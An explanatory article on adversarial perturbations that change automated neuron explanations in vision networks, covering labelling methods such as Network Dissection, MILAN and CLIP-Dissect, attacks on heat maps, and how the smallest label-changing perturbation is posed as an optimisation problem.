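# The smallest adversarial perturbations that change a neuron's explanation

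## What is a neuron explanation, and how is it computed?

A neuron explanation is a short description, such as "bus" or "green grass", that an automated method gives of what one component of a neural network responds to. Researchers use these descriptions in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. An image classifier has thousands of components, too many to inspect by hand, so the methods run a large collection of images through the network and compare each component's responses with what the images show. The description therefore depends on the images as well as on the network. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) reported that changes to the images alone, too small for the eye to notice, can change the description. They posed the search for the smallest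 such change as an optimisation problem.

### Neurons, activation maps and concepts

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers and outputs one score per possible label, such as "bedroom" or "bus station". Work on neuron explanations in vision began with convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output. A filter computes one number at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. The grid of numbers that one filter produces for one image is an activation map. Srivastava and colleagues follow earlier practice and treat a filter's entire output, called a channel, as a single neuron, because the same filter weights produce every value in it. A neuron in this sense is also called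 a unit.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single neurons have roles that a word could describe. They used a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of its fifth convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo this rotation, so the network classifies exactly as well as before. The number of distinct human concepts that matched some channel fell by 80%, so individual neurons evidently match human concepts more often than arbitrary mixtures do. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

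To label a neuron, a researcher also needs a probing dataset (the images to run through the network) and a concept set (the list of candidate descriptions). Bau and colleagues built both by merging five existing collections of annotated images into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Broden has 63,296 images, and its concepts fall into six categories: objects, scenes, object parts, textures, materials and colours. Annotations mark individual pixels for objects, parts and materials, and whole images for textures and scenes. An automatic procedure gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". On average, an object class has 491 sample images, a scene class 38 and a colour class 59,250.

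### From activations to a label

Srivastava and colleagues showed that Network Dissection and a later method, MILAN, share one pipeline of three steps. Write f_i(x) for the activation map of neuron i on image x. Step 1 sets a threshold for the neuron:

T_i = the largest t for which P[f_i(x) > t] ≥ η

The probability is taken over every position of every activation map in the probing dataset, so a fraction η of the neuron's activations on that dataset lie above T_i. Network Dissection uses η = 0.005, or one value in 200.

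Step 2 turns each map into a mask. Activation maps are coarser than the images, so the method first stretches them to image size by bilinear interpolation, B, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. It then writes 1 wherever the stretched map reaches the threshold and 0 everywhere else:

M_i(x) = [B(f_i(x)) ≥ T_i]

Step 3 compares the masks with every concept c in the concept set C and keeps the best match:

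label(i) = argmax over c in C of sim({(x, M_i(x)) : x in D}, c)

Here D is the probing dataset, and sim is the similarity function, which scores how well a concept fits the neuron's masks. The argmax returns the concept with the highest score. The two methods differ mainly in the similarity function they use.

Network Dissection uses intersection over union, or IoU. Let L_c(x) be the annotated mask of concept c in image x. Then

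IoU(i, c) = Σ |M_i(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_i(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images. The score is 1 when the two masks coincide and 0 when they never touch. Bau and colleagues restrict the sums to images that have at least one label in the same category as c; otherwise a neuron would lose points for activating on a bus in a picture where nobody had labelled the objects.

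In a constructed example, the probing images contain 100,000 pixels in total. With η = 0.005, the mask contains 500 of them. "Bus" covers 2,000 pixels, 300 of them inside the mask, so the union is 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels and the IoU is 300/2,200 = 0.136. "Bed" covers 1,500 pixels, 100 of them inside the mask, so its IoU is 100/1,900 = 0.053. If no other concept has a higher IoU than "bus", the label is "bus".

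The quantile fixes the size of the mask. If all of this neuron's activations double, the threshold doubles too, and the mask keeps the same 500 pixels. The mask depends on the ranking of the activations, and a pixel can enter only if another drops out. However, the share of full-size pixels above the threshold may not be exactly 0.5%, because several values can tie at the threshold and because Bau and colleagues compute the quantile on the coarse maps before stretching them. The threshold is computed over the whole dataset, so changing the activations in some images can shift T_i and, with it, the masks in unchanged images.

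A fixed mask size also limits the score. Even if all 500 mask pixels fell on buses, the IoU for "bus" would be 500/2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector of a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, as "bus" and "bed" both do here, they keep the one with the highest IoU. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is surprisingly low, and that even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units reach it for any concept. The limit explains some of the low scores on widespread concepts, but it doesn't address the paper's other objection, that overlap shows where a neuron activates but not whether the network uses the neuron to recognise buses.

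Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge labels for neurons whose role humans could interpret. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the crowdworkers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

Network Dissection can only give labels that Broden contains. A neuron for something outside the list scores badly or gets the nearest available word. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, searches over free text. It represents a neuron by an exemplar set E: the 15 images that activate the neuron most, each with a mask over the regions where activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. The score of a description d is its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that set:

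PMI(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is the log probability that a person would describe these regions as d. The second is the log probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron, and subtracting it penalises phrases that suit almost everything.

Suppose people would call the regions "a building" with probability 0.5 and "the top of a building" with probability 0.1, and would use these phrases for a random neuron with probabilities 0.05 and 0.001. The PMI scores are log 10 and log 100, so the narrower phrase scores higher even though fewer people would choose it. Hernandez and colleagues found that plain PMI yields clumsy English because it discourages common words such as "the", so they multiply log p(d) by a weight λ = 0.2. With that weight, "a building" scores higher, at −0.09 against −0.92 for "the top of a building" (in natural logarithms).

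MILAN learns these probabilities from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people describing each neuron. They then trained an image-captioning network to approximate p(d | E) and a small language model to approximate p(d). The captioning network proposes candidate descriptions, and MILAN picks the one with the highest weighted score. MILAN therefore computes similarity with two neural networks, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's agreement with human descriptions was between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. MILAN also made some mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

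*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without any human annotation of neurons or pixels. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and a fitting text receive similar vectors. For every probing image and every candidate concept, it takes the inner product of the two CLIP vectors, which gives a table with one column of scores per concept. It then averages each of the neuron's activation maps to a single number per image, which gives one more column. The label is the concept whose column best matches the neuron's. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly for the matching, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The method instead uses SoftWPMI, a relative of MILAN's score in which an image can belong to the neuron's exemplar set to a degree between 0 and 1.

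CLIP-Dissect doesn't need pixel masks and works with any image collection and any word list. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The method labels five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in four minutes. Each neuron in the final layer stands for a class, so its correct label is known. On 267 of these neurons, with the Broden concepts as candidate labels for both methods, CLIP-Dissect named the exact class for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%. Oikarinen and Weng also checked 500 random neurons themselves and found that CLIP-Dissect's description was a good match for 65.5%, so roughly a third of the labels were doubtful even on unaltered images.

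### A common definition, and the methods now in use

Two works from 2025 describe these methods in a common form. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a neuron as a function f from images to numbers and a concept as a function c from images to probabilities. The explanation is the concept in the set with the highest similarity, sim(f, c). Researchers can't compute this similarity over all possible images, so they estimate it on the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues derive statistical guarantees on the estimate when the images are randomly sampled.

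Under this definition, f need not be a channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that returns one number per input. This includes directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning where the original neurons had several.

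The same work shows how much the explanation depends on the similarity function. For example, if six probing images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the first three, the right label is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron.

| Candidate label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
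|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests from these failures, one that deletes half of a concept's labels at random and one that adds spurious labels, and checked whether the score fell under each of 18 measures. Only five measures passed both tests, including IoU, which Network Dissection uses.

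Researchers are still developing mask-based labelling. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still compares masks and looks for logical combinations of concepts, but replaces Broden's fixed annotations with a segmentation model that accepts any text. Most newer methods, though, build on models that connect images and language. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address a common error, such as labelling a neuron for cartons "cat" because cats like to sit in boxes. They pair each activating image with a similar one that does not activate the neuron, and remove what the two have in common before choosing the label. They apply this to channels of convolutional networks and to sparse-autoencoder features.

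*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) goes further by generating the test images. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then uses the score to propose the next concept. After ten rounds and a final summary, the best-scoring concept becomes the label. One neuron's label began as "pool table" and ended as "weightlifting". The paper compares LINE with CLIP-Dissect; INVERT, which selects concepts from labelled images; and Describe-and-Dissect, which captions image crops and has a language model summarise the captions. On ResNet-50, a generated picture of LINE's label activated the neuron more than a random photograph did 97% of the time, against 85% to 88% for the other three methods. This measure, the AUC, failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues,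 so the margin deserves some caution. LINE ranks first in four of six comparisons by correlation, which passed those tests.

Sparse autoencoders have become popular for vision models, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They had a language model infer a feature's concept from captioned image patches, then use that concept to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other patches. Their score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It did not correlate with the usual interpretability measures, and those measures did not correlate with one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead compare features with human-annotated concepts and find that having more features can make the match worse. Because there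 is no settled standard for a correct label, showing that a label has changed is much easier than showing that a correct label has become wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their attacks on Network Dissection and MILAN, which Zaigrajew and colleagues no longer include in their benchmark. But the current methods keep the step that matters, picking whichever concept scores highest on a set of images. LINE is a partial exception in its source of images, because it uses existing photographs only to choose its starting candidates.

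### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that someone computes in order to alter a system's output. An image x is a list of numbers, the perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. To call δ small one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a whole list. Srivastava and colleagues use the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any single value:

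‖δ‖∞ = max over k of |δ_k|

Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 2/255, about 0.008, changes each value by at most two steps, so a red value of 120 stays between 118 and 122. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and all of them can change by up to two steps at once without raising the norm. The norm is only a rough measure of how visible a perturbation is, because turning a single black pixel white gives the maximum norm of 1, though few viewers would notice the change.

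The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm an attacker may give the perturbation δ. Srivastava and colleagues tried budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and kept every value of x + δ between 0 and 1 so that it was still a valid image.

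## How does an attack on an explanation differ from an attack on a classification?

An attack on a classification changes one image so that a network assigns it the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed it as a search for the smallest such change. Take a classifier f, an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class l that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the perturbation r that solves

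minimise ‖r‖₂
subject to f(x + r) = l
and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first constraint is the attacker's goal, and the second keeps the result a valid image. The attack does not change the network's weights.

Szegedy and colleagues couldn't solve this problem exactly for a deep network. Instead, they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low when the network confidently assigns class l, and c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. They then searched for a value of c at which the network classified x + r as l. With this method they made AlexNet classify pictures of quite different things as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps of 1/255.

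Random changes of that size have very little effect. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network classified 51% of them correctly. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

### Attacks on heat maps

Researchers attacked explanations of single predictions before anyone attacked neuron labels. One such explanation is the attribution map, a heat map that scores each pixel's importance to one prediction. The simplest kind is the gradient map, h(x) = ∂g/∂x, where g(x) is the network's score for the class it predicts. It measures how fast that score changes as each pixel changes.

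Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that change the map I(x) but not the class:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
and prediction(x + δ) = prediction(x)

D measures the difference between two maps. The 2013 problem was to find the smallest perturbation that produces the desired class. Here, the class is a constraint and the size of the perturbation has a fixed limit.

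Ghorbani and colleagues used three versions of D. One lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses. They tested the attacks on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They attacked gradient maps as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two related methods that compare the image with a neutral reference image. Each attack took 300 small steps. Lowering the top scores and moving the centre both changed the maps far more than random changes of ±ε to every pixel, and the predicted class never changed. In one example of the third version, with ε equal to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the attack moved the importance in a trailer truck's map to the cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the most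 robust of the three methods.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They minimised

‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where g now stands for the full list of class outputs and γ sets how strictly these must stay the same. The target was the map of some other image, so that a photograph of a dog could receive the heat map of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

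More recent attacks need less access to the model or work on newer networks. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only a model's predictions and explanations, and it changes the image in a single step. It finds an image that the model confidently assigns to the original's second-ranked class, then blends that image's most important pixels into the original with a weight of 3% to 15%. On ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this changed the explanation maps more than Gaussian noise of the same strength. It also altered the images slightly more than the noise, so the comparison somewhat favours the attack.

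*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP's heat maps, which show how similar each patch of an image is to a text. The attack could move the map towards "ground" while keeping the prediction "bench". No class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average in any of the tests. The overlap (IoU) between the top-scoring patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, but 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, where most of the highlighted area stayed in place.

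### Why gradient maps require second derivatives

All of these attacks except the one-step blend adjust the image by following gradients, so the attacker has to differentiate the objective with respect to the pixels. In a classification attack, the objective contains the network's output, which only has to be differentiated once. A gradient map is already a derivative of the output, so differentiating it gives the Hessian, the table of second derivatives ∂²g/∂x_i∂x_j for every pair of pixel values.

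Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU, a function that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. As a constructed example, take an image of two pixels and the score

g = 3x₂ + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is three times the brighter pixel. At (0.52, 0.50) the gradient map is (3, 0), and at (0.50, 0.52) it is (0, 3). The score is 1.56 both times. A change of 0.02 per pixel, about five steps of 1/255, has reversed the explanation and left the output alone. Gradient descent would not find this change, because a very small step from either point leaves the map exactly as it was.

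Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. With β = 100, the map at (0.52, 0.50) is about (2.64, 0.36), and it changes whenever a pixel does, so the attacker can tell in which direction to change the pixels. Both groups then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, where the attacks still worked.

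The two-pixel example also shows why such small changes are enough. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient map is perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere. If it bends sharply, a short step along the surface turns the perpendicular a long way while the score stays constant. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on this effect for softplus networks whose gradient does not get too close to zero:

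‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

In this formula, h is the gradient map rescaled to length 1, p and p₀ are nearby images with the same score, and d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the condition that the two scores be equal. They showed, by adding up the Hessian along any path between the two images, that the map changes by at most H*·L, where H* is an upper limit on the Hessian's size and L is the path's length.

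Both results are upper limits. Low curvature rules out a large change over a short distance, but the theorems don't show that high curvature must produce one. The experiments on smoothing support the curvature account more directly. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues computed maps with softplus (β around 1) in place of ReLU. In the two-pixel example, the explanation then changes only from (1.515, 1.485) to (1.485, 1.515), which is too small a difference to notice. On VGG-16, smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. The 2020 work reduced curvature during training and also produced more stable maps, although its main test used random noise rather than an attack.

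Ghorbani and colleagues give the number of pixels as a second cause. In a simple network with score q(wᵀx), where w is a list of weights, a perturbation δ changes each entry of the gradient map by the relative amount wᵀδ · q″/q′. If the attacker changes every pixel value by ε, with δ = ε·sign(w), then wᵀδ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When w has length 1 and is spread evenly over d pixel values, that sum is √d, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Many tiny changes therefore add up to a large one, as they do in classification attacks. In this simple network, the same perturbation also changes the score. In deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most affects the map can be perpendicular to the one that most affects the prediction, so an attacker may be able to change one without the other.

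Protecting a network's predictions from attack doesn't guarantee stable explanations. In adversarial training, a network learns to keep its predictions constant under small perturbations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that this makes heat maps sparser but can make them less stable, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restores stability.

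Relabelling a neuron takes only first derivatives, because a neuron's activation is an output of one of the network's layers, just as a class score is an output of the last layer. Srivastava and colleagues lower the neuron's average activation on pixels that show the source concept and raise it on pixels that show the target concept. For this they need ∂f_i/∂x, which a ReLU network provides without smoothing. The difficulty is that the threshold and the argmax that turn activations into a label do not respond smoothly to small changes. Attacking the CLIP heat maps that Babadi and Karimipour studied also takes only first derivatives, because those maps are similarities between vectors and not gradients.

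### What has to change and what has to stay the same

An attack on a classification can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, because a class either changes or it doesn't. A heat map can change by any amount, so "the smallest perturbation that changes the map" means little until someone decides how much change counts. This is presumably why attacks on maps either limit the perturbation's size and maximise the change, or trade one against the other. Network Dissection's labels are discrete, so Srivastava and colleagues could return to the 2013 question and look for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. MILAN's labels are phrases, so an attack on them needs a cut-off to separate a new description from a rewording.

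The neuron-label problem also involves many images at once, because Network Dissection pools pixels from the whole probing dataset to score a concept. The attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, and their combined effect determines the label. In the earlier constructed example, the neuron got the label "bus" with 300 mask pixels on buses and 100 on beds. If 78 pixels move from buses to beds, the IoU becomes 0.0975 for "bus" and 0.0977 for "bed", and the label changes to "bed". Those 78 pixels can be spread across many photographs, so none has to change much. But an attacker who can alter only one photograph may be unable to move enough pixels.

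Attacks on heat maps usually keep the prediction fixed. If the class changed too, a different map would be no surprise, since it would explain a different prediction, and the user might notice the wrong class. An attack on a neuron's label doesn't need this constraint, because labelling a neuron doesn't involve the network's predictions. Srivastava and colleagues therefore let the predictions change and measured the effect afterwards. When they changed the label of one VGG-16 neuron from "buses" to "beds", the network's accuracy on the probing images fell by less than 2%. They conclude that checking accuracy would be a poor way to detect the attack. However, they altered 800 of 36,500 images in their main demonstration on this neuron, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 2.2 percentage points even if the network had misclassified every altered image. The small drop is therefore weak evidence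 about how the network classified those images. An auditor who looked for unusual errors image by image might learn more.

An attack can also do the reverse, changing the prediction while the explanation still looks right. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) distinguishes this "explanation-preserving" attack from the "prediction-preserving" kind and notes that theoretical work on robust attribution has mostly dealt with the latter. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out an explanation-preserving attack on time series classifiers in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. In one case, they altered a heart recording that the classifier had correctly called normal. The classifier then called it abnormal, and the explanation highlighted the stretch of signal they had picked in advance. Their attack minimises the distance between the explanation and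 a reference explanation, while keeping the perturbation within an L-infinity budget and making the classifier predict a chosen class.

Wang and colleagues also found that the two goals conflict. An ordinary classification attack slightly changes nearly every point of the signal, and they proved that, under certain conditions, a single step of this kind spreads importance over the whole recording. The total importance outside the reference region grows with the number of points there. A plausible explanation highlights one short stretch, so they alter frequencies only within a few connected segments. The resulting attack is harder to detect by checking explanations than one that scrambles the heat map, because the explanation still looks plausible.

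### Judging success without a correct answer

When an attack makes a classifier label a picture "ostrich", anyone can see that the picture doesn't show one. A heat map can't be checked this way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the question of which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance in its own way. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

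Researchers therefore measure how much a map changes, and the result depends on the measure. Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Random changes with ε = 8 left an overlap of under 30%, although the overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact. How far the map's centre moved matched people's impression of change better, and random changes moved it only a little. A low overlap alone is weak evidence that a viewer would draw a different conclusion.

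Similar problems arise with neuron labels. For Network Dissection, Srivastava and colleagues count an untargeted attack as a success if the word changes at all. For MILAN, they compare the old and new descriptions using F1-BERT, a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, and count a score of 0.642 or less as a success. They chose this cut-off by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves and finding the value that gave equally many errors in each direction. A change from "birds" to "human faces" scores 0.27 and plainly changes the meaning. But a change from "plants" to "green grass" scores 0.49 and also counts as a success, though an auditor might not care about the difference.

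Ghorbani and colleagues also distinguish a fragile explanation from a broken method. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one image. After the attack, it correctly measures the sensitivity at the altered image, and the two sensitivities differ because the network is fragile. One could defend neuron labels in the same way, since the altered images do activate the neuron in the way the new label describes. That defence is weaker for a label, because people read "bed detector" as a statement about how the neuron behaves on ordinary images, and the attacker hasn't changed that behaviour.

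### Who controls the altered data

In most of these attacks, the attacker must control the specific input that the system is about to process. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a credit decision. A user could alter the input so that the explanation seems to show a decision based on an unacceptable feature, then dispute the result. The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the model.

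| Attack | Data altered | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | One image | Gradients of the classifier's loss |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | One image | Gradients of the heat map |
| Pesce and colleagues | One image | Predictions and explanations, and images of another class |
| Wang and colleagues | One time series | Full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method |
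| Srivastava and colleagues | Part of a probing dataset | Gradients of the neuron's activation, and masks of where each concept appears |

An attacker using Srivastava and colleagues' method doesn't need to know the similarity function. An attacker who also lacks the concept masks can use the neurons' own masks from a clean run instead, but can then choose only among labels that some neuron already has. The attacker does need to be able to change the probing dataset. An outsider could do this while the dataset is being sent over a network, or by secretly gaining access to where it is stored.

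An attack on an explanation is more troubling when the model's developer supplies the dataset. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a vision model for bias by looking for neurons that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor uses the developer's images to label the neurons and checks those images for tampering. If the model is biased, the developer has a motive to alter the images imperceptibly so that the incriminating neurons get harmless labels. The developer doesn't need to change the model, but could also tamper with its weights. Skin colour may be harder to hide this way than some other concepts, because labels for colours were harder to change than labels for objects in the same experiments.

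Auditors could gather their own images, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that no auditor can collect a validation dataset for every task. Their argument is convincing for specialised fields such as medical imaging, where suitable images are hard to get and researchers have already used neuron explanations on networks that outline brain tumours. It is less convincing for everyday photographs. Broden is public, so an auditor can download it and compare it pixel by pixel with the developer's copy. CLIP-Dissect accepts any collection of images without annotations, and LINE generates most of its test pictures itself.

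Even in a specialised field, an auditor could relabel the neurons using a small independent sample of images and look for disagreements. Some labels would differ even without an attack, because a label always depends on the images used to produce it, so the auditor would need to know how much disagreement to expect from unmanipulated data.

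## How is the smallest explanation-changing perturbation written as an optimisation problem?

An optimisation problem consists of the quantities one may choose, an objective to make as small as possible, and constraints that every choice must satisfy. Srivastava and colleagues write the search for the smallest perturbation that relabels neuron i as

minimise over δ_1, …, δ_N: max over j of ‖δ_j‖∞
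subject to label_i({x_j + δ_j}) ≠ label_i({x_j})
and x_j + δ_j ∈ [0, 1]^l for every j

Here x_1, …, x_N are the images in the probing dataset, and l is the number of colour values in one image.

### The parts of the problem

The attacker chooses a perturbation δ_j for every image. This generalises the 2013 classification problem, which had only one perturbation. For Broden's 63,296 images, each 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, the attacker must choose about 9.5 billion numbers.

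The objective takes a maximum twice, first over the colour values within each image and then over the images. If the norms for three images are 1/255, 3/255 and 0, the objective is 3/255. Joining the perturbations of all the images into one long list and taking its L-infinity norm would give the same value.

Without the first constraint, the best choice would be to change nothing. The constraint contains the whole labelling procedure, from the threshold to the argmax. Its right-hand side is the label computed from the original images, which the attacker knows in advance. The label on the left depends on all the perturbations together, so the attacker can't solve the problem exactly by treating each image separately.

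Broden's annotated concept masks stay the same when the pixels change. A later version of Network Dissection gets its masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines the objects in an image. If that model processes the perturbed images, the perturbation could change the concept masks as well as the neuron's activations.

For MILAN, the first constraint has to include the F1-BERT cut-off of 0.642. Without the cut-off, a mere rewording would satisfy the constraint, such as the change from "vehicle windows" to "car windows", which Srivastava and colleagues list with a score of 0.942.

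Under the second constraint, a colour value of 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, even if the objective would allow more. No valid change can exceed 1, so the optimum is at most 1 whenever some set of valid images changes the label. If no such set exists, the feasible set is empty and the optimum is infinite by convention, as would happen with a neuron that outputs zero for every valid image.

### Minimising a shared budget

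An equivalent form treats the perturbation budget ε as one more quantity to choose:

minimise ε
subject to ‖δ_j‖∞ ≤ ε for every j
and label_i({x_j + δ_j}) ≠ label_i({x_j})
and x_j + δ_j ∈ [0, 1]^l for every j

The two forms have the same optimum. For any perturbations that change the label and keep the images valid, the new problem requires ε to be at least as large as each ‖δ_j‖∞. The smallest such ε is the largest of these norms, which is the objective of the original problem.

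The second form replaces the nested maximum with the inequalities −ε ≤ δ_jk ≤ ε for every colour value k of every image j. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) uses the same reformulation to find the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a single handwritten digit.

With ε fixed, the problem is to decide whether any perturbation within this budget can change the label. A perturbation allowed under one budget is also allowed under every larger one, so binary search can find the smallest sufficient budget, halving the range of possible budgets with each answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a solver for fixed budgets can find minimum perturbations of a single image this way. If the budget must be a whole number of steps of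 1/255, eight yes-or-no answers are enough.

However, each "no" requires a proof, because an attack that fails at 2/255 leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. A successful attack at 3/255 shows that the optimum is at most 3/255. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) make this distinction for classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, while a lower bound must rule out every attack below it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines the minimum as the radius of the largest L-infinity ball that is centred on an image and contains no adversarial example.

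### Requiring a particular label

In a targeted attack, the neuron must receive one chosen concept t. Write s_c(δ) for the similarity score of concept c after the attacker has applied all the perturbations. Leaving ties aside, the label is t exactly when

s_t(δ) > s_c(δ) for every concept c other than t

With K concepts, this gives K − 1 inequalities, which replace the first constraint of the untargeted problem. All of them are needed because the target can overtake the source concept and still have a lower IoU than a third concept. Suppose "bus" has an IoU of 0.136, "car" 0.08 and "bed" 0.053. If a perturbation lowers "bus" to 0.07, raises "bed" to 0.075 and leaves "car" unchanged, the neuron's label becomes "car" even though "bed" has overtaken "bus".

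Some targeted attacks on classifiers need only one inequality. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, look for the smallest change to a handwritten digit that makes a network assign the target class a probability of at least 0.6. The probabilities add up to 1, so no other class can have more than 0.4. IoU scores don't add up to 1, because a pixel can belong to several concepts at once. A high score for "bed" doesn't rule out a higher score for "furniture", so the attacker has to compare the target concept's score with every other concept's.

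An attacker may also accept any of several labels. For classification, Tjeng and colleagues require the predicted class to lie in a set T of acceptable targets. The same constraint would suit the developer who wants to hide a neuron that responds to skin colour, since any harmless label would do. It also suits MILAN, where many phrases express the same target. Srivastava and colleagues count a targeted attack on MILAN as successful when the F1-BERT score between the new description and the target exceeds 0.642.

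### The untargeted optimum is the smallest targeted optimum

If a neuron's label is no longer "bus", it must be some other concept. The perturbations that solve the untargeted problem are therefore all those that produce "bed", together with all those that produce "food", and so on through the concept set. The smallest perturbation in this combined collection is the smallest one found in any of its parts:

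ε*(untargeted) = min over t ≠ source of ε*(t)

where ε*(t) is the optimum of the targeted problem for concept t. An untargeted attack can thus never need a larger budget than a targeted one, provided that the attacker solves both problems exactly.

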